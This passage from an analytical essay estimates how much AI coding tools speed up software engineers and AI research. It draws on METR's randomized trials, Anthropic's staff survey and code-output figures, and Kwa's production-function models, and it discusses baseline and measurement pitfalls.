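Suppose again that only the tools have changed, so G is 1. The next table shows the results for a company whose output has doubled since it had only the earlier tools, and for another that now produces twice what it would without AI. It uses METR's estimate of 0.84 and Cui and colleagues' estimate of 1.26.

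| Help from earlier tools (U0) | Output doubled since the earlier tools: total effect | Output is double the no-AI level: incremental effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 1.68 | 2.38 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1.26 | 2.52 | 1.59 |

If U0 is 0.84, part of the first company's doubling only made up for the time its earlier tools wasted. Setting U0 to 1 would overstate the total effect as 2 instead of 1.68. For the second company, it would understate the new tools' improvement.

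An analyst setting limits on U0 should therefore not assume that it is at least 1. If the upper limit is 1.3 and the lower limit is 0.84 instead of 1, a doubling of output implies a total effect of 1.68 to 2.6, instead of 2 to 2.6.

Large organisations probably employ both kinds of people. If the earlier tools gave half the staff an uplift of 0.84 and the other half an uplift of 1.26, and both halves would produce the same amount without AI, the company's U0 would be 1.05. This is close to 1, even though the tools changed everyone's output considerably.

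AI companies are hard to place in this range. Their engineers are experienced, like the developers in METR's trial, but their code is often newer. Anthropic's was at most about three years old in 2024, compared with ten years for the average project in the trial. Newer code and recently hired staff both make it more likely that AI helped.

### What Anthropic's staff reported

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers about their use of Claude. On average, they said they used it in 59% of their work and that it made them 50% more productive. They estimated that a year earlier, they had used it in 28% of their work and it had made them 20% more productive.

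Twelve months earlier was August 2024, half a year before Anthropic released Claude Code, so the 20% is mainly an estimate of what chatbots contributed. August 2024 also falls in the year that Anthropic's prospectus uses as the baseline for its 45-fold increase in code. If the staff are right, U0 for that comparison is about 1.2, at least when measured as productivity.

Anthropic describes the change over the year as a "2-3x increase". This refers to the productivity gain from Claude, which rose 2.5-fold, from 20% to 50%. Productivity itself rose from 1.2 to 1.5 times what it would have been without Claude, an increase of only 25% if nothing else changed.

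The number of pull requests merged per engineer per day rose by 67% when Anthropic's engineering organisation adopted Claude Code, which Anthropic says roughly agrees with the 50%. But the engineers already had chatbots, so the 67% is closer to a comparison with earlier tools. The 25% increase from the survey is therefore a better match, and it agrees much less closely with the 67%. The periods may not match exactly, and smaller pull requests or staff changes could also explain part of the gap.

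The survey has several weaknesses, most of which Anthropic acknowledges. About half the respondents answered a post in the company's internal chat channels, where people with strong opinions about Claude may have been more likely to respond. The answers were not anonymous, and the respondents work for the company that makes Claude. They also had to remember how productive they had been a year earlier.

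METR's trial is another reason for caution, because its developers believed AI had sped them up when it had actually slowed them down. Anthropic replies that the tasks on which AI slowed those developers resemble those its own staff choose not to give Claude. This may be true, but METR's developers were also free to decide when to use AI, and they often misjudged when to use it.

Self-reports can also be too low. In the 2022 trial of Copilot, participants estimated an average productivity gain of 35%, but their measured times implied a gain of about 126%. Analysts therefore cannot apply a standard correction to such estimates.

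The ratio of the two answers may be more reliable than either answer alone. If staff overestimated their productivity with Claude by the same factor in both years, the errors would cancel and the increase would still be 25%. But people impressed with today's Claude might remember the older version as less useful than it was, which would make U0 too low and the increase too large. The same problem affects the METR (2026) survey's figure of 1.3 for March 2025, which respondents gave a year later.

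### Why faster coding is not equally faster research

The AI Futures Project has published lower figures for the same period. It estimates that AI multiplied the pace of AI research by between about 1.03 and 1.08 during 2024, and by 1.09 when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025. These figures are the judgements of six people, including members of the group and a co-author of its original timelines model. Each person estimated the multiplier for a series of past models. They set it at 1 for GPT-2, a 2019 model that was almost useless for research.

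The group combined the estimates by subtracting 1 from each, taking the geometric mean of the results, and adding 1 back. This gives low estimates more weight than an ordinary average would. For instance, if one person says 1.02 and another says 1.18, subtracting 1 leaves 0.02 and 0.18. Their geometric mean is 0.06, so the combined estimate is 1.06, while the ordinary average is 1.10.

These estimates of the pace of research are consistent with the larger gains in the trials, which measured the speed of coding. Suppose the staff of an AI laboratory spend 40% of their time coding, and AI makes them 1.27 times as fast at it, as in Google's trial. For work that used to take 100 hours, the coding now takes about 31.5 hours instead of 40, while everything else still takes 60. The total falls to about 91.5 hours, so the staff work about 1.09 times as fast overall.

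If the laboratory's computing power stays the same, Kwa's formula implies that research speeds up by a factor of 1.09^0.55, or about 1.05, which is within the AI Futures Project's range for 2024. The same calculation gives the following results for the other trials that timed tasks.

| Trial | Uplift in coding | Uplift in all work, if 40% is coding | Uplift in the pace of research |
|---|---|---|---|
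| Peng and colleagues | 2.26 | 1.29 | 1.15 |
| Paradis and colleagues | 1.27 | 1.09 | 1.05 |
| Becker and colleagues | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

The calculation is only an illustration. It assumes that coding takes up 40% of the time; if the share were 60%, Google's figure would translate into a pace of 1.08. The formula also leaves out some of the ways coding affects research. If chips sit idle while researchers finish their code, the pace could rise by more than the formula gives, because faster coding would also put more of the available computing power to use. The pace could rise by less if AI mainly helps with programs that matter little to the research.

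But an analyst who used 1.27 as the pace of research in a model would overstate the excess over 1 by a factor of more than five, using 0.27 instead of 0.05.

In late 2024, people working on the AI 2027 forecast asked four researchers at leading AI companies how much AI was speeding up research progress. The median answer was a factor of 1.15, but one of the surveyors suspected that at least two of the four had not distinguished faster work from faster progress. The baseline for comparison was having no AI from after 2022. This still includes the original Copilot, so the answers leave out whatever code completion had already contributed by then.

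### The estimates side by side

The table below gives all the results as uplift. The best choice for U0 depends on what the analyst is comparing. The estimate by Cui and colleagues, scaled down for staff who did not use the tool, is the closest match for a company's record of pull requests. METR's trial is the closest match for the time that experienced people need for familiar work. Only the AI Futures Project's figures refer to the pace of research, and they are not based on an experiment.

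| Source | AI tools | Baseline | What it measures | Uplift (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Copilot, 2022 | Web search and Stack Overflow, no chatbots | Time on one small task | 2.26 (1.3–9) |
| Cui and colleagues | Copilot, from 2022 | No Copilot, but possibly chatbots | Tasks completed at work | 1.26 (1.06–1.46) |
| Paradis and colleagues | Three features in Google's editor, 2024 | The same editor with these features off | Time on one larger task | 1.27 (0.97–1.67) |
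| Becker and colleagues | Mostly Cursor with Claude, early 2025 | No generative AI | Time on developers' own tasks | 0.84 (0.72–0.98) |
| Anthropic | Claude, August 2024 | Imagined work without Claude | Productivity as staff remembered it | 1.2 (no interval) |
| AI Futures Project | AI models of 2024 | Imagined research with almost no AI help | Pace of AI research | 1.03–1.08 (range over the year) |
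| AI Futures Project | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Imagined research with almost no AI help | Pace of AI research | 1.09 (no interval) |

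## What does an eightfold rise in code per engineer say about research output?

Anthropic's record of its own code output is the best-documented comparison between current AI tools and an earlier period. In June 2026, Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers were merging eight times as much code per day into the company's shared codebase as in earlier years. A month later, Kwa used this figure to estimate how much more research each researcher was getting done. The simplest version of the calculation gives 2.8 times as much.

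How much research output rises when code per engineer rises eightfold depends mostly on how much of a researcher's job is coding and whether a line of code in 2026 is worth as much as a line in 2024, and less on the baseline.

### Which years are the baseline?

Anthropic describes the baseline in more than one way. The introduction compares today's engineers with those of 2021–2025. Later, Anthropic says that output per engineer stayed constant from 2021 to 2024 and was eight times the 2024 level in the second quarter of 2026. Kwa uses the 2021–2024 average. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* uses 2024 in the text and "before the introduction of coding agents" in a caption.

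Output was flat until 2024, so a baseline of 2024 alone is almost the same as one covering 2021–2024. Including 2025 raises the baseline, because output had begun to climb. Kwa puts the last quarter of 2025 at 2.5 times the earlier level. Suppose the four quarters of that year were 1, 1.2, 1.7 and 2.5 times the earlier level, an average of 1.6. If each year counts equally, the average for 2021–2025 is then 1.12 times the 2024 level, and eight times that average is about 9 times the 2024 level. If Anthropic grew so fast that half of all the days its engineers worked in those five years fell in 2025, the average is 1.3, and eight times that is 10.4.

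Anthropic probably meant 2024, since the quarterly figures Kwa gives reach 8.0 when the years up to 2024 are set to 1. The introduction is likely just loosely worded.

Anthropic also writes that "the typical engineer" merged eight times as much, but Kwa points out that the figure is total code divided by the number of contributors, so it doesn't show how much more the median contributor merged. If nine engineers merge 4 times as much as before and the tenth, who runs many agents at once, merges 44 times as much, the average is 8.

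### From code to research

Kwa divides a researcher's time between coding and everything else, such as planning experiments, interpreting results and talking to colleagues. The simplest version of the model is a Cobb-Douglas function, which economists often use for output that needs more than one input:

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of working time researchers spent on coding before they had AI. In this model, researchers who want to maximize their research output keep spending that same share on coding, however fast coding becomes.

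Suppose code output rises by a factor of M and the amount of other work stays the same. Research output then rises by a factor of

U = M^β

With M = 8 and β = 0.5, U is the square root of 8, or 2.83. An eightfold rise in code is three doublings, and each doubling raises research output by 41%.

This U is a serial uplift, and it assumes that AI did not make the other half of the job more productive. If AI also made that half 1.3 times as productive, U would be 3.22.

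The value of β is a guess. Kwa chose 0.5 because it was roughly the median of what people considered reasonable when asked, and says that a more thorough analysis should vary it. The result is sensitive to this choice:

| Share of time spent coding before AI (β) | Uplift from eight times the code |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.87 |
| 0.4 | 2.30 |
| 0.5 | 2.83 |
| 0.6 | 3.48 |

Uplift is above 2 only if researchers used to spend more than a third of their time coding. People who build training systems may have spent that much, but people who mostly decide which experiments to run may not have, and Anthropic's average includes both groups.

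### If code can replace other work

The Cobb-Douglas function also fixes how well extra code can make up for a lack of other work, because it sets the elasticity of substitution, σ, to 1. Kwa's more general version, a CES function, lets σ vary. If σ is 0, research needs code and other work in fixed proportions, so extra code is useless without more of the other work. If σ is large, one can replace the other. For instance, a researcher who can quickly code a test of every idea doesn't have to think as hard about which idea is best.

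The general version distinguishes how much code researchers produce, M, from how fast they produce it, g. These can differ because researchers may spend more or less of their time on coding once it becomes faster. If they divide their time to get the most research done, then

U = [β × g^(σ − 1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ − 1))

M = g^σ / U^(σ − 1)

Anthropic published M but not g. For any given σ, however, there is only one coding speed that would lead researchers to produce exactly eight times as much code, and that speed determines the uplift. Kwa gives these results for β = 0.5:

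| σ | Coding speed (g) | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift barely changes across the rows, although researchers work very differently. They code 23 times as fast when σ is 0.5 and spend most of the time they save on other work, whereas when σ is 2 they code less than five times as fast but spend nearly all their time coding.

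Kwa explains this with an approximation that holds when σ is close to 1:

change in ln U ≈ β(1 − β) × [(ln M)²/2 − ln M] × (σ − 1)

A higher σ has two opposite effects on the estimate. Researchers spend more of their time coding, so a given rise in code implies a smaller gain in coding speed, which lowers the estimate by the term ln M. But any gain in speed is worth more, because code can replace other work, which raises the estimate by the term (ln M)²/2. The two terms cancel when ln M is 2, or M is about 7.4. At M = 8 they nearly cancel, and U stays within 3% of 2.83 for any σ between 0.5 and 2.

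Kwa calls this a mathematical coincidence. The estimate is stable because Anthropic's figure for one quarter happened to be close to 7.4, and it would have been less stable a few quarters later.

The eightfold rise also rules out σ = 0, the case where research needs code and other work in strictly fixed proportions. Even if coding became instantaneous, researchers could do only twice as much of the other half of the job, so they would need only twice as much code. Kwa also rejects values between 0 and 0.5, because an eightfold rise would then require researchers to code more than 23 times as fast as before and spend less than 17% of their time coding.

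This argument works only if researchers produce code because research needs it. Someone who already believes that code and other work are hard to substitute for each other could instead conclude from the eightfold rise that researchers are writing more code than is useful.

### If AI helps more with easy code

AI probably speeds up simple scripts more than code where a mistake could ruin an expensive training run. Each line of a simple script is probably also worth less, so counting all lines equally overstates the gain.

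To allow for this, Kwa splits coding into low-stakes and high-stakes work. Together they still take half of researchers' time, and one is hard to substitute for the other (σ = 0.5). Kwa also assumes that the speedup on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code, so if AI makes someone 27 times as fast at simple scripts, it makes them 3 times as fast at delicate work.

| Low-stakes share of coding time before AI | Speedup on low-stakes code | Speedup on high-stakes code | Uplift in research |
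|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.4 | 2.1 | 2.33 |
| 70% | 13.8 | 2.4 | 2.39 |
| 50% | 22.6 | 2.8 | 2.49 |
| 30% | 44.9 | 3.6 | 2.66 |

In this version, researchers still produce eight times as many lines, but the value of their code rises by a factor of only 5.4 to 7.1 (the squares of 2.33 and 2.66). Kwa considers shares outside this range implausible. At 10%, for example, low-stakes coding would have to be about 139 times as fast.

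The range of 2.33 to 2.66 understates the real uncertainty because it comes from varying only one assumption. Changing how well the two kinds of code substitute for each other moves the result by up to 17% at the 30% share. Nobody has measured the cube-root relationship either. Kwa's overall central estimate is about 2.5.

### If chatbots had already raised code output

Kwa calls 2021–2024 the pre-AI period, but also says the uplift comes "from coding agents alone". The second description is more accurate. If nothing but the tools changed, 2.83 is the incremental effect of agents on a company that already had chatbots and code completion. To get the total effect, an analyst has to multiply M by whatever the earlier tools had already added to code output:

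| Effect of earlier tools on code output | Code output now, relative to no AI | Total effect on research (β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 2.83 |
| 1.1 | 8.8 | 2.97 |
| 1.25 | 10 | 3.16 |

The incremental effect is 2.83 in every row. The total effect rises by at most 12%, because coding is only half of research work and a 25% gain in code becomes a 12% gain in research output. Changing β from 0.5 to 0.6 would raise the estimate by twice as much.

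Anthropic's engineers had chatbots from 2023, yet they merged no more code in 2024 than in 2021, which seems at first to support the first row. Anthropic also says that Claude wrote only a low single-digit percentage of merged code before Claude Code appeared in February 2025. If that share was 3%, and people wrote as many lines themselves as before, chatbots raised code output by about 3%.

But a chatbot can help without writing any of the final code, for example by explaining why a program crashes so that an engineer can fix it by hand. Anthropic also says its method for attributing code to Claude has gaps, and lines pasted from a chat window are presumably harder to trace than a file that an agent wrote. A record that Anthropic describes only as constant could also include a rise of several percent, which would be hard to see on a chart scaled to show an eightfold one.

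A large gain is harder to hide. Engineers may have coded faster and spent the time they saved on other work, but in Kwa's model that alone can't keep output flat. Even when code and other work go together in fixed proportions, people who code 1.25 times as fast produce 11% more code, because the extra work they now have time for requires more code. For output to stay flat, something else must also have reduced it.

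The flat record is hard to reconcile with the 20% productivity gain that Anthropic's staff remembered for August 2024. If the whole gain came from faster coding and β is 0.5, code output should have risen by 44%, since the square root of 1.44 is 1.2. Other changes would then have had to cut output by 31% to keep the record flat. More likely, chatbots helped mostly with work other than producing code, or staff overestimated the help. In the first case, the tools of 2024 affected research in a way that counting code cannot detect, and correcting M would miss it.

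Estimating the total effect also requires the value of β from before any AI tools, and staff may no longer remember it. If σ is 0.5 and chatbots made coding 1.25 times as fast, researchers who used to spend 50% of their time coding would spend 47% on it. A survey about how people worked in 2024 would give 47%, which is right only for the incremental effect.

### What is a line of code worth?

All these estimates assume that a line merged in 2026 is as useful as one merged before agents. If the new lines are only half as useful, the eightfold rise amounts to a fourfold increase in useful code, which gives an uplift of 2 with β at 0.5. If they are any less useful than that, uplift falls below 2.

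AI may use more lines to do the same thing. Kwa checked this with data from METR's trial of early-2025 tools, using the ten developers who had finished tasks both with and without AI. They added an estimated 1.83 times as many lines per pull request when they could use AI (95% interval 1.22 to 2.57). METR's own figure from the same trial, a 47% increase, is adjusted for the expected length of each task. Kwa calls the 1.83 estimate "sketchy". If it is right, the eightfold rise shrinks to a 4.4-fold increase in code, and the model with low-stakes and high-stakes code then gives an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08.

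Kwa replies that the timing of the increase limits how much of it verbosity can explain. Code output per person was 2.5 times the baseline at the end of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. AI was already writing most of the code by the end of 2025, so the later rise can't come mainly from wordier AI code replacing concise human code, unless newer models write much wordier code than older ones, and Kwa's impression is that they don't.

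This is a good argument against a very large correction, but a given model's verbosity can change. As Kwa also notes, people who produce code quickly may stop reading it, and then nobody removes the unnecessary parts. Anthropic could settle much of this with its internal data by taking samples of code from 2024 and 2026, having an AI system delete every line the program does not need, and comparing how much is left.

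Other code works but hardly matters. Kwa's examples from METR include a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on each other and a complete redo of a project's statistics for a single check. People would never have written these by hand. Kwa suggests a lower limit on their value. If AI cuts such a task from 25 hours by hand to one, the researcher could have spent that one hour on core work. The result should therefore be worth at least an hour of core work, or 4% of the value of 25 hours of core work.

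That limit is low enough to affect the uplift estimate. If half of the code merged in 2026 is worth only 10% as much per line as the rest, the eightfold increase is equivalent to a 4.4-fold one, and uplift falls to 2.1. The general model already accounts for some of this lower value, because extra code is worth less and less when σ is small. A further discount is justified only if people write more low-value code than the model predicts.

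Engineers might write too much code if they like using AI or want to look productive. Anthropic says it doesn't reward people for the number of lines they write, which removes one motive. Kwa still thinks it's plausible that people code too much because coding has become more fun. Developers in METR's trial misjudged how much AI helped them, but Kwa attributes this partly to inexperience, which is not a problem at Anthropic.

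But not all the new work is trivial. In April 2026, Claude produced more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors in Anthropic's programming interface a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Nobody would have spent that long on it, so the fixes were worth less than four years of an engineer's ordinary work, but they solved a real problem. It is less clear how much they helped research. Anthropic's codebase includes the products it sells, and Kwa acknowledges that research would have sped up by less if the gains were concentrated outside research.

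The average also depends on who counts as a contributor. If a hundred engineers each merge 8 units and 25 people from other departments each merge 1, the average falls to 6.6, which understates the engineers' increase. If many occasional contributors stopped coding after 2024, the average would have risen even if everyone else's output had stayed the same. Kwa thinks a large effect of this kind is unlikely.

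Nate Rush, a co-author of METR's trial, takes these problems more seriously. Rush thinks a twofold uplift for a single researcher is plausible, but objects to concluding this so firmly from one metric. In a comment that Kwa quotes, Rush suggests that AI might be 1.5 times as verbose and that about half of the code might have very little value. The true increase in code would then be closer to 2.5-fold, which gives an uplift of about 1.6. Rush is also more worried than Kwa about which people the average covers.

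Kwa argues that the uplift could be below 2 only if at least one of these problems had a very large effect and AI helped little outside coding. With Rush's numbers, two moderate effects are enough to bring it below 2, because they multiply. Any help from AI with other work would raise the estimate. Code output alone therefore supports an uplift between 1.5 and 3 for the second quarter of 2026, and allowing for earlier tools would raise that range by about a tenth.

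### Faster researchers and Anthropic's doubling threshold

Kwa converts the 2.83-fold speedup of researchers into a speedup of research by applying the exponent of 0.55 from Greenblatt's formula, which gives 2.83^0.55 = 1.77. If earlier tools had already raised code output by a factor of 1.25, the result would be 1.88. Redwood Research's later guess implies an exponent of about 0.4, which would turn 2.83 into 1.5.

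In the April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic described its own acceleration. Kwa quotes it as "well short of a sustained, AI-attributable doubling" of the pace of progress, and as mostly affecting engineering rather than research judgment. Kwa sees no contradiction, because a researcher uplift of 2.83 is a different quantity from a pace of 1.77. The estimates were also lower when the system card came out. The latest complete quarter was then the first of 2026, when code output was 5.8 times the baseline, and the same calculation gives an uplift of 2.4 and a pace of 1.6. Whether 1.6 is "well short" of 2 is debatable, but any discount for verbosity would lower it further.

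Anthropic compares its progress with a doubling because a doubling is one of the thresholds in its safety policy. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) gives the policy's definition, which requires one year to bring the progress that would take two years at the baseline pace. The policy distinguishes this from doubling researchers' productivity. With the exponent of 0.55, researchers would have to work 3.5 times as fast to double the pace, which takes 12.4 times as much code in the simplest version of Kwa's model.

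The policy also specifies the baseline. According to Zinner, Anthropic compares the current pace with what it would expect if AI contributed little to research, and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such a contribution. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so faster progress from more staff or chips does not count by itself. This comparison measures something close to AI's total effect, which includes the help from earlier tools.

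Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported an independent group's finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that earlier point, in late 2025, Anthropic's engineers already had coding agents, and the company had fewer chips. The doubling could therefore understate the total effect of AI, because it leaves out what those agents already contributed, or overstate it, because it includes the effect of the extra chips.

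Anthropic's position changed during 2026. In its August risk report, it put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. It was fairly confident that the 2025 speedup was mostly due to causes other than AI, but considered AI a key factor in the faster trend since then. METR reviewed the unredacted version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's figures. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

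On November 10, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner stresses that Anthropic based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows this because it applies when Anthropic either observes or expects a doubling. The announcement therefore can't confirm that the pace had already doubled, so it can't be used to check Kwa's estimate.

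### The forty-five-fold figure

In Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on October 26, the company replaced the eightfold figure with the 45-fold one, which covers the third quarter of 2026. If Anthropic measured the same thing both times, output developed like this:

| Quarter | Code per engineer relative to 2024 | Growth over the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 2.5 | |
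| Q1 2026 | 5.8 | 2.3-fold |
| Q2 2026 | 8 | 1.4-fold |
| Q3 2026 | over 45 | over 5.6-fold |

If output had grown 2.3-fold again, it would have reached about 19 times the 2024 level in the third quarter. Either agents suddenly began to produce far more code, or the two figures measure different things.

The descriptions are similar but not identical. In June, Anthropic counted lines merged per engineer per day and defined a contributor as anyone who had written code in the past twelve months. In the prospectus, as Europa Press translates it, Anthropic refers to the volume of code contributed to its codebase per engineer. Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, points out that the prospectus does not define a contribution, which could be a line, an edit or a set of changes. The prospectus also doesn't explain how much of the code is used without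 human correction.

The same question applies to another figure in the prospectus, where Anthropic says Claude wrote over 90% of code contributions in September. In June, Anthropic had said that Claude wrote over 80% of merged code, and 90% or more when scripts and experimental code were included. The September figure could mean that Claude's share of merged code had risen, or that Anthropic was now using the broader count. If the 45-fold figure also includes scripts and experiments, it is not comparable with the eightfold figure.

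Even if the measure is the same, Kwa's method no longer gives a clear answer. At M = 45, the term (ln M)²/2 is much larger than ln M, and near σ = 1 the estimate is about forty times as sensitive to σ as it was at M = 8. Solving Kwa's equations with β = 0.5 gives:

| σ | Uplift at M = 8 | Uplift at M = 45 | Coding speed needed for M = 45 | Share of time spent coding at M = 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
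| 0.5 | 2.75 | 3.7 | 550 | 4% |
| 1 | 2.83 | 6.7 | 45 | 50% |
| 2 | 2.91 | 12.2 | 23 | 96% |

The highest estimate is now more than three times the lowest. Accounting for earlier tools changes the estimates much less. If those tools had already raised code output by a factor of 1.25, the estimate for σ = 1 would rise from 6.7 to 7.5.

The last two columns give some reason to doubt the extremes, since engineers are unlikely to code 550 times as fast as in 2024 or to do almost nothing but code. Anthropic reported in June that reviewing code had become a bottleneck and that staff had far more ideas than they could pursue. Both suggest that extra code was a poor substitute for other work, so σ is more likely below 1 than above it.

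But the model also fits the situation less well than it did. It assumes that people's time limits how much code they produce. By 2026, an engineer could give an agent hours of work and leave it to run, so the amount of code depended increasingly on how many agents the company could afford to run. Code volume can grow quickly when that happens. Anthropic notes that the public code site GitHub received about one billion commits in 2025 and was on course for 14 billion in 2026. Much of this probably came from agents, and the growth doesn't show that programmers had become 14 times as productive.

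Anthropic's doubling threshold provides a rough check on the 45-fold figure. With σ = 1, an uplift of 6.7 implies that research was progressing 2.8 times as fast as without agents (6.7^0.55). Yet in November, Anthropic did not claim to have observed even a doubling from its current models. For research to be less than twice as fast, the 45-fold rise in code would have to be equivalent to a rise of less than 12.4-fold in 2024-style code, so the average new line would be worth at most 28% of an old one. With the lower exponent of 0.4, the limit is a 32-fold rise, and a new line could be worth up to 71% of an old one. This check is imprecise because progress becomes visible only months after the research that produced it.

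## Can people still show or tell us how they would work without AI?

To measure the total effect of today's AI tools, researchers need a baseline of how people work without AI. They can have people work without it or ask them to imagine doing so. Both were easier in 2022, when few programmers had AI tools.

### METR's second trial

In METR's trial of early-2025 tools, which found that AI slowed experienced developers down, the developers agreed to do about half of their tasks without AI. METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 to see what newer tools had changed. It recruited 57 developers, 10 from the first trial and 47 new ones. The new developers came from a wider range of open-source projects, including smaller and younger ones. As before, METR decided at random which tasks all the developers could use AI on. The data cover more than 800 tasks. METR paid developers $50 an hour, down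 from $150 in the first trial.

| Group | Change in task time with AI (confidence interval) | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 10 returning developers | −18% (−38% to +9%) | 1.22 (0.92 to 1.61) |
| 47 new developers | −4% (−15% to +9%) | 1.04 (0.92 to 1.18) |

Both intervals include no effect. If the estimates are right, uplift for the returning developers rose from 0.84 in the first trial to 1.22, which would make the newer tools about 1.45 times as useful as the older ones. But 0.84 is the average for all 16 original developers, including the six who didn't return. Based on conversations with participants, METR thinks developers probably gain more from AI now than in early 2025, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

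### Missing developers and missing tasks

METR distrusts these results mainly because of who took part and what they worked on. A growing share of developers said they would not want to do half of their work without AI, even for $50 an hour on tasks they chose themselves. The developers who expect the most from AI are therefore the most likely to be missing from the study. The pay cut probably also discouraged some developers from taking part, although METR thinks higher expectations of AI were the main reason they declined.

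Developers who did take part often held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. One developer avoided submitting issues that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 hours by hand. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that each take 5 hours by hand and 4 with AI, and two that each take 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. All ten would take 80 hours by hand and 36 with AI, an uplift of 2.2. If she withholds the two long ones, the rest take 40 hours by hand and 32 with AI, and the uplift falls to 1.25. Random assignment can't correct this, because she removes the tasks before anyone assigns them.

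Developers also left some tasks unfinished after they were assigned. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people give up on the tasks that would take longest without AI, the tasks they do finish make work without AI look faster than it is.

METR concludes that its estimates are probably lower bounds. This is true only if developers have some idea of where AI helps them. In the first trial, developers were wrong about whether AI helped on average, but they did relatively better with it on tasks where they had expected large savings. That makes METR's conclusion plausible but doesn't show how large the bias is. According to METR, the missing developers and tasks are a minority, which limits the bias, but they may include the heaviest users of AI, who matter most to anyone studying AI companies.

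Other problems could bias the result in either direction. Developers who used agents often worked on something else while they waited, so they found it hard to say how long the first task had taken. If someone spends 10 minutes instructing an agent and checking its work, and the agent runs for 40 minutes in between, the task took either 10 minutes or 50. If the same task would take 50 minutes by hand, the uplift is 5 by the first count and 1 by the second. Some developers also said the quality of their work differed with AI, for example in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote, so the times with and without AI may not be for equivalent work.

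METR is now changing the design and is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, so that more people follow the rules. It could also give everyone the same fixed tasks, which would stop developers from withholding the ones they dread. Another option is to have each developer work either entirely with AI or entirely without it. Developers would then pick and choose tasks less, but even more people might refuse to take part, and the results would be less precise. Work without AI also becomes more expensive to observe as tools improve. At $150 an hour, a task that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI costs $3,000 to observe without AI and $300 with it. METR is therefore also looking at evidence that doesn't require anyone to give up AI.

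### Out of practice

Even if everyone agreed to take part, people who have used AI for years may be slower without it than they used to be. In Anthropic's 2025 staff survey, some engineers said they were losing deep expertise because they got less hands-on practice. One found it "harder and harder to actually take the time to learn something" when output came so easily. By May 2026, another Anthropic employee had not personally written any code for about five months.

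On the imaginary team from earlier, engineers finish 60 features a month with AI and would finish 20 without it. Suppose lack of practice cuts the 20 to 16. The total effect then rises from 3 to 3.75, even though the tools haven't changed and the team still finishes 60 features a month with them. If the company ran the same trial every year, it could mistake its engineers' growing dependence on AI for better tools.

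Whether 16 or 20 is the right baseline depends on the question. A manager estimating how much output the team would lose in an outage tomorrow should use 16. A historian estimating how much more the team produces than it would if AI coding tools had never existed should use 20, because the engineers would have stayed in practice. People may also regain their skills. If the team got back to 20 after a month of working by hand, a one-day trial would show a larger uplift than a three-month trial.

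The remarks by Anthropic's staff don't show how much slower they would be. Ten developers did tasks by hand in both of METR's trials, but the tasks were different, so their times can't easily show this either. The loss is probably small for experienced people, such as the participants in METR's follow-up, who had a median of 10 years' experience, most of it from before coding agents. It could be much larger for someone who learned to program with AI and has never worked without it. Existing code may also become harder to edit by hand, since an engineer at Anthropic who gave up AI would now have to work on a codebase that Claude mostly wrote.

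Lack of practice makes measured uplift larger, while refusals and withheld tasks make it smaller. A trial could therefore produce a plausible number because two large errors happened to cancel.

### Tasks that AI has made cheap

People also choose different work once they have AI. Some developers told METR that they had moved towards tasks that suit agents. In Anthropic's 2025 staff survey, 27% of employees' work with Claude was on tasks nobody would otherwise have done. Employees used Claude in about 60% of their work, so such tasks made up roughly a sixth of everything they did.

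"Time saved" can therefore refer to the tasks people chose because they had AI or to the tasks they would have done anyway, and the two can differ widely. In an example from METR's survey report, a researcher works 40 hours a week, and AI does not speed up her usual work. She now spends 4 of those hours on a small website that would have taken her 120 hours by hand, and the other 36 on her usual work. Without AI, all of this would have taken 156 hours, so she appears to work 3.9 times as fast, even though her uplift on the work she would have done anyway is 1.

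If she chooses her tasks well, her gain in value is between 1 and 3.9. It is at least 1 because she could have ignored the website and worked as before, and at most 3.9 because she could have produced everything she did in 156 hours without AI. If the website is worth as much to her project as 12 hours of her usual work, the week was worth 48 hours of that work and the gain is 1.2. For the gain to be 3.9, the website would have to be worth 120 hours of her usual work, which would already have made it worth building by hand.

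But people do not always choose well. If the researcher built the website for fun, and it is worth only one hour of her usual work, she delivered 37 hours' worth of value in a 40-hour week. Measured by value, AI made her slightly less productive, but counting the hours saved would still give 3.9.

METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimates the time saved on tasks that people chose when they had AI. It uses 5,305 transcripts of seven METR technical staff working with Claude Code in January 2026. An AI model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced software engineer without AI tools, and the analysis compared this with the time the staff spent. The resulting time-savings factors range from about 1.5 to 13. They cover only work given to Claude Code, including any tasks that nobody would have done by hand. METR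 treats the factors as a soft upper bound and believes that true uplift is substantially lower.

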